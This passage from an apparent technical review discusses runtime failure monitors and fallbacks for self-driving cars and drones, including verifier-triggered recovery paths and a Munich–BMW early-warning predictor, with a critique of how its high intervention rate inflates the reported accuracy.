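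Xu and colleagues' tests on a small vehicle and Cofer's taxiing demonstration both let an alarm trigger a fallback and reported the outcome. Neither alarm depended on the image being unfamiliar.

In *AutoAgent0*, the fallback starts when a verifier finds that none of the driving network's proposed paths meets its safety criteria, rather than when the input is novel. A recovery policy then proposes another path, which the verifier also checks. This method targets failure directly and needs no examples of past crashes, because the criteria describe a safe path. It can still fail if the verifier relies on the same incorrect perception of the road as the driving network.

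Sinha and colleagues came closest to a full test of a novelty alarm. In their 500 simulated drone deliveries, the drone always reached its fallback. The experiment tested whether the drone could wait safely for a language model's answer, but it did not vary how many observations the monitor needed before raising the alarm.

### Evidence from public roads

No operator of self-driving cars appears to have published how long its monitors take to detect a distribution shift on the road, or how often their alarms come before a failure. The nearest public evidence comes from a research project at the Technical University of Munich with BMW, which Kuhn, Hofbauer and colleagues (2022) describe in *Introspective Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving Using Late Fusion of State and Camera Information*.

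An early-warning method from German researchers learns from real failures, labeled as the moments when a safety driver had to take over. One model estimates from camera images whether the situation is generally difficult, such as a busy city street. Another detects fast changes in the car's own data, such as sudden braking or swerving. The system averages the two models' estimated probabilities of failure. According to the trade site mfgrobots, the evaluation covered 14 hours of automated driving on public roads and about 2,500 interventions. The system predicted them up to seven seconds ahead with an accuracy above 85% and a false-positive rate of 20%. NVIDIA's *German Researchers Develop Early Warning AI for Self-Driving Systems* gives the same lead time and accuracy, and reports an improvement of more than 15% over earlier failure predictors.

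Seven seconds of warning would be enough for most fallbacks, and is far more than the 1.9 s in the braking example. But 2,500 interventions in 14 hours is one every 20 s, so about a third of the driving time fell within seven seconds before an intervention. Predicting failures is much easier when they are this common. In a car that needs an intervention once in thousands of kilometres, a 20% false-positive rate would make nearly all alarms false, and engineers would need years of driving by a large fleet to collect 2,500 examples.

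The lead times also run from the alarm to the driver's takeover, whereas a shift detector looks for conditions outside the range of the training data. Many of the takeovers may have happened in heavy but familiar traffic. To measure detection delay on the road, an operator would also have to record when conditions left that range, which a log of interventions does not show.
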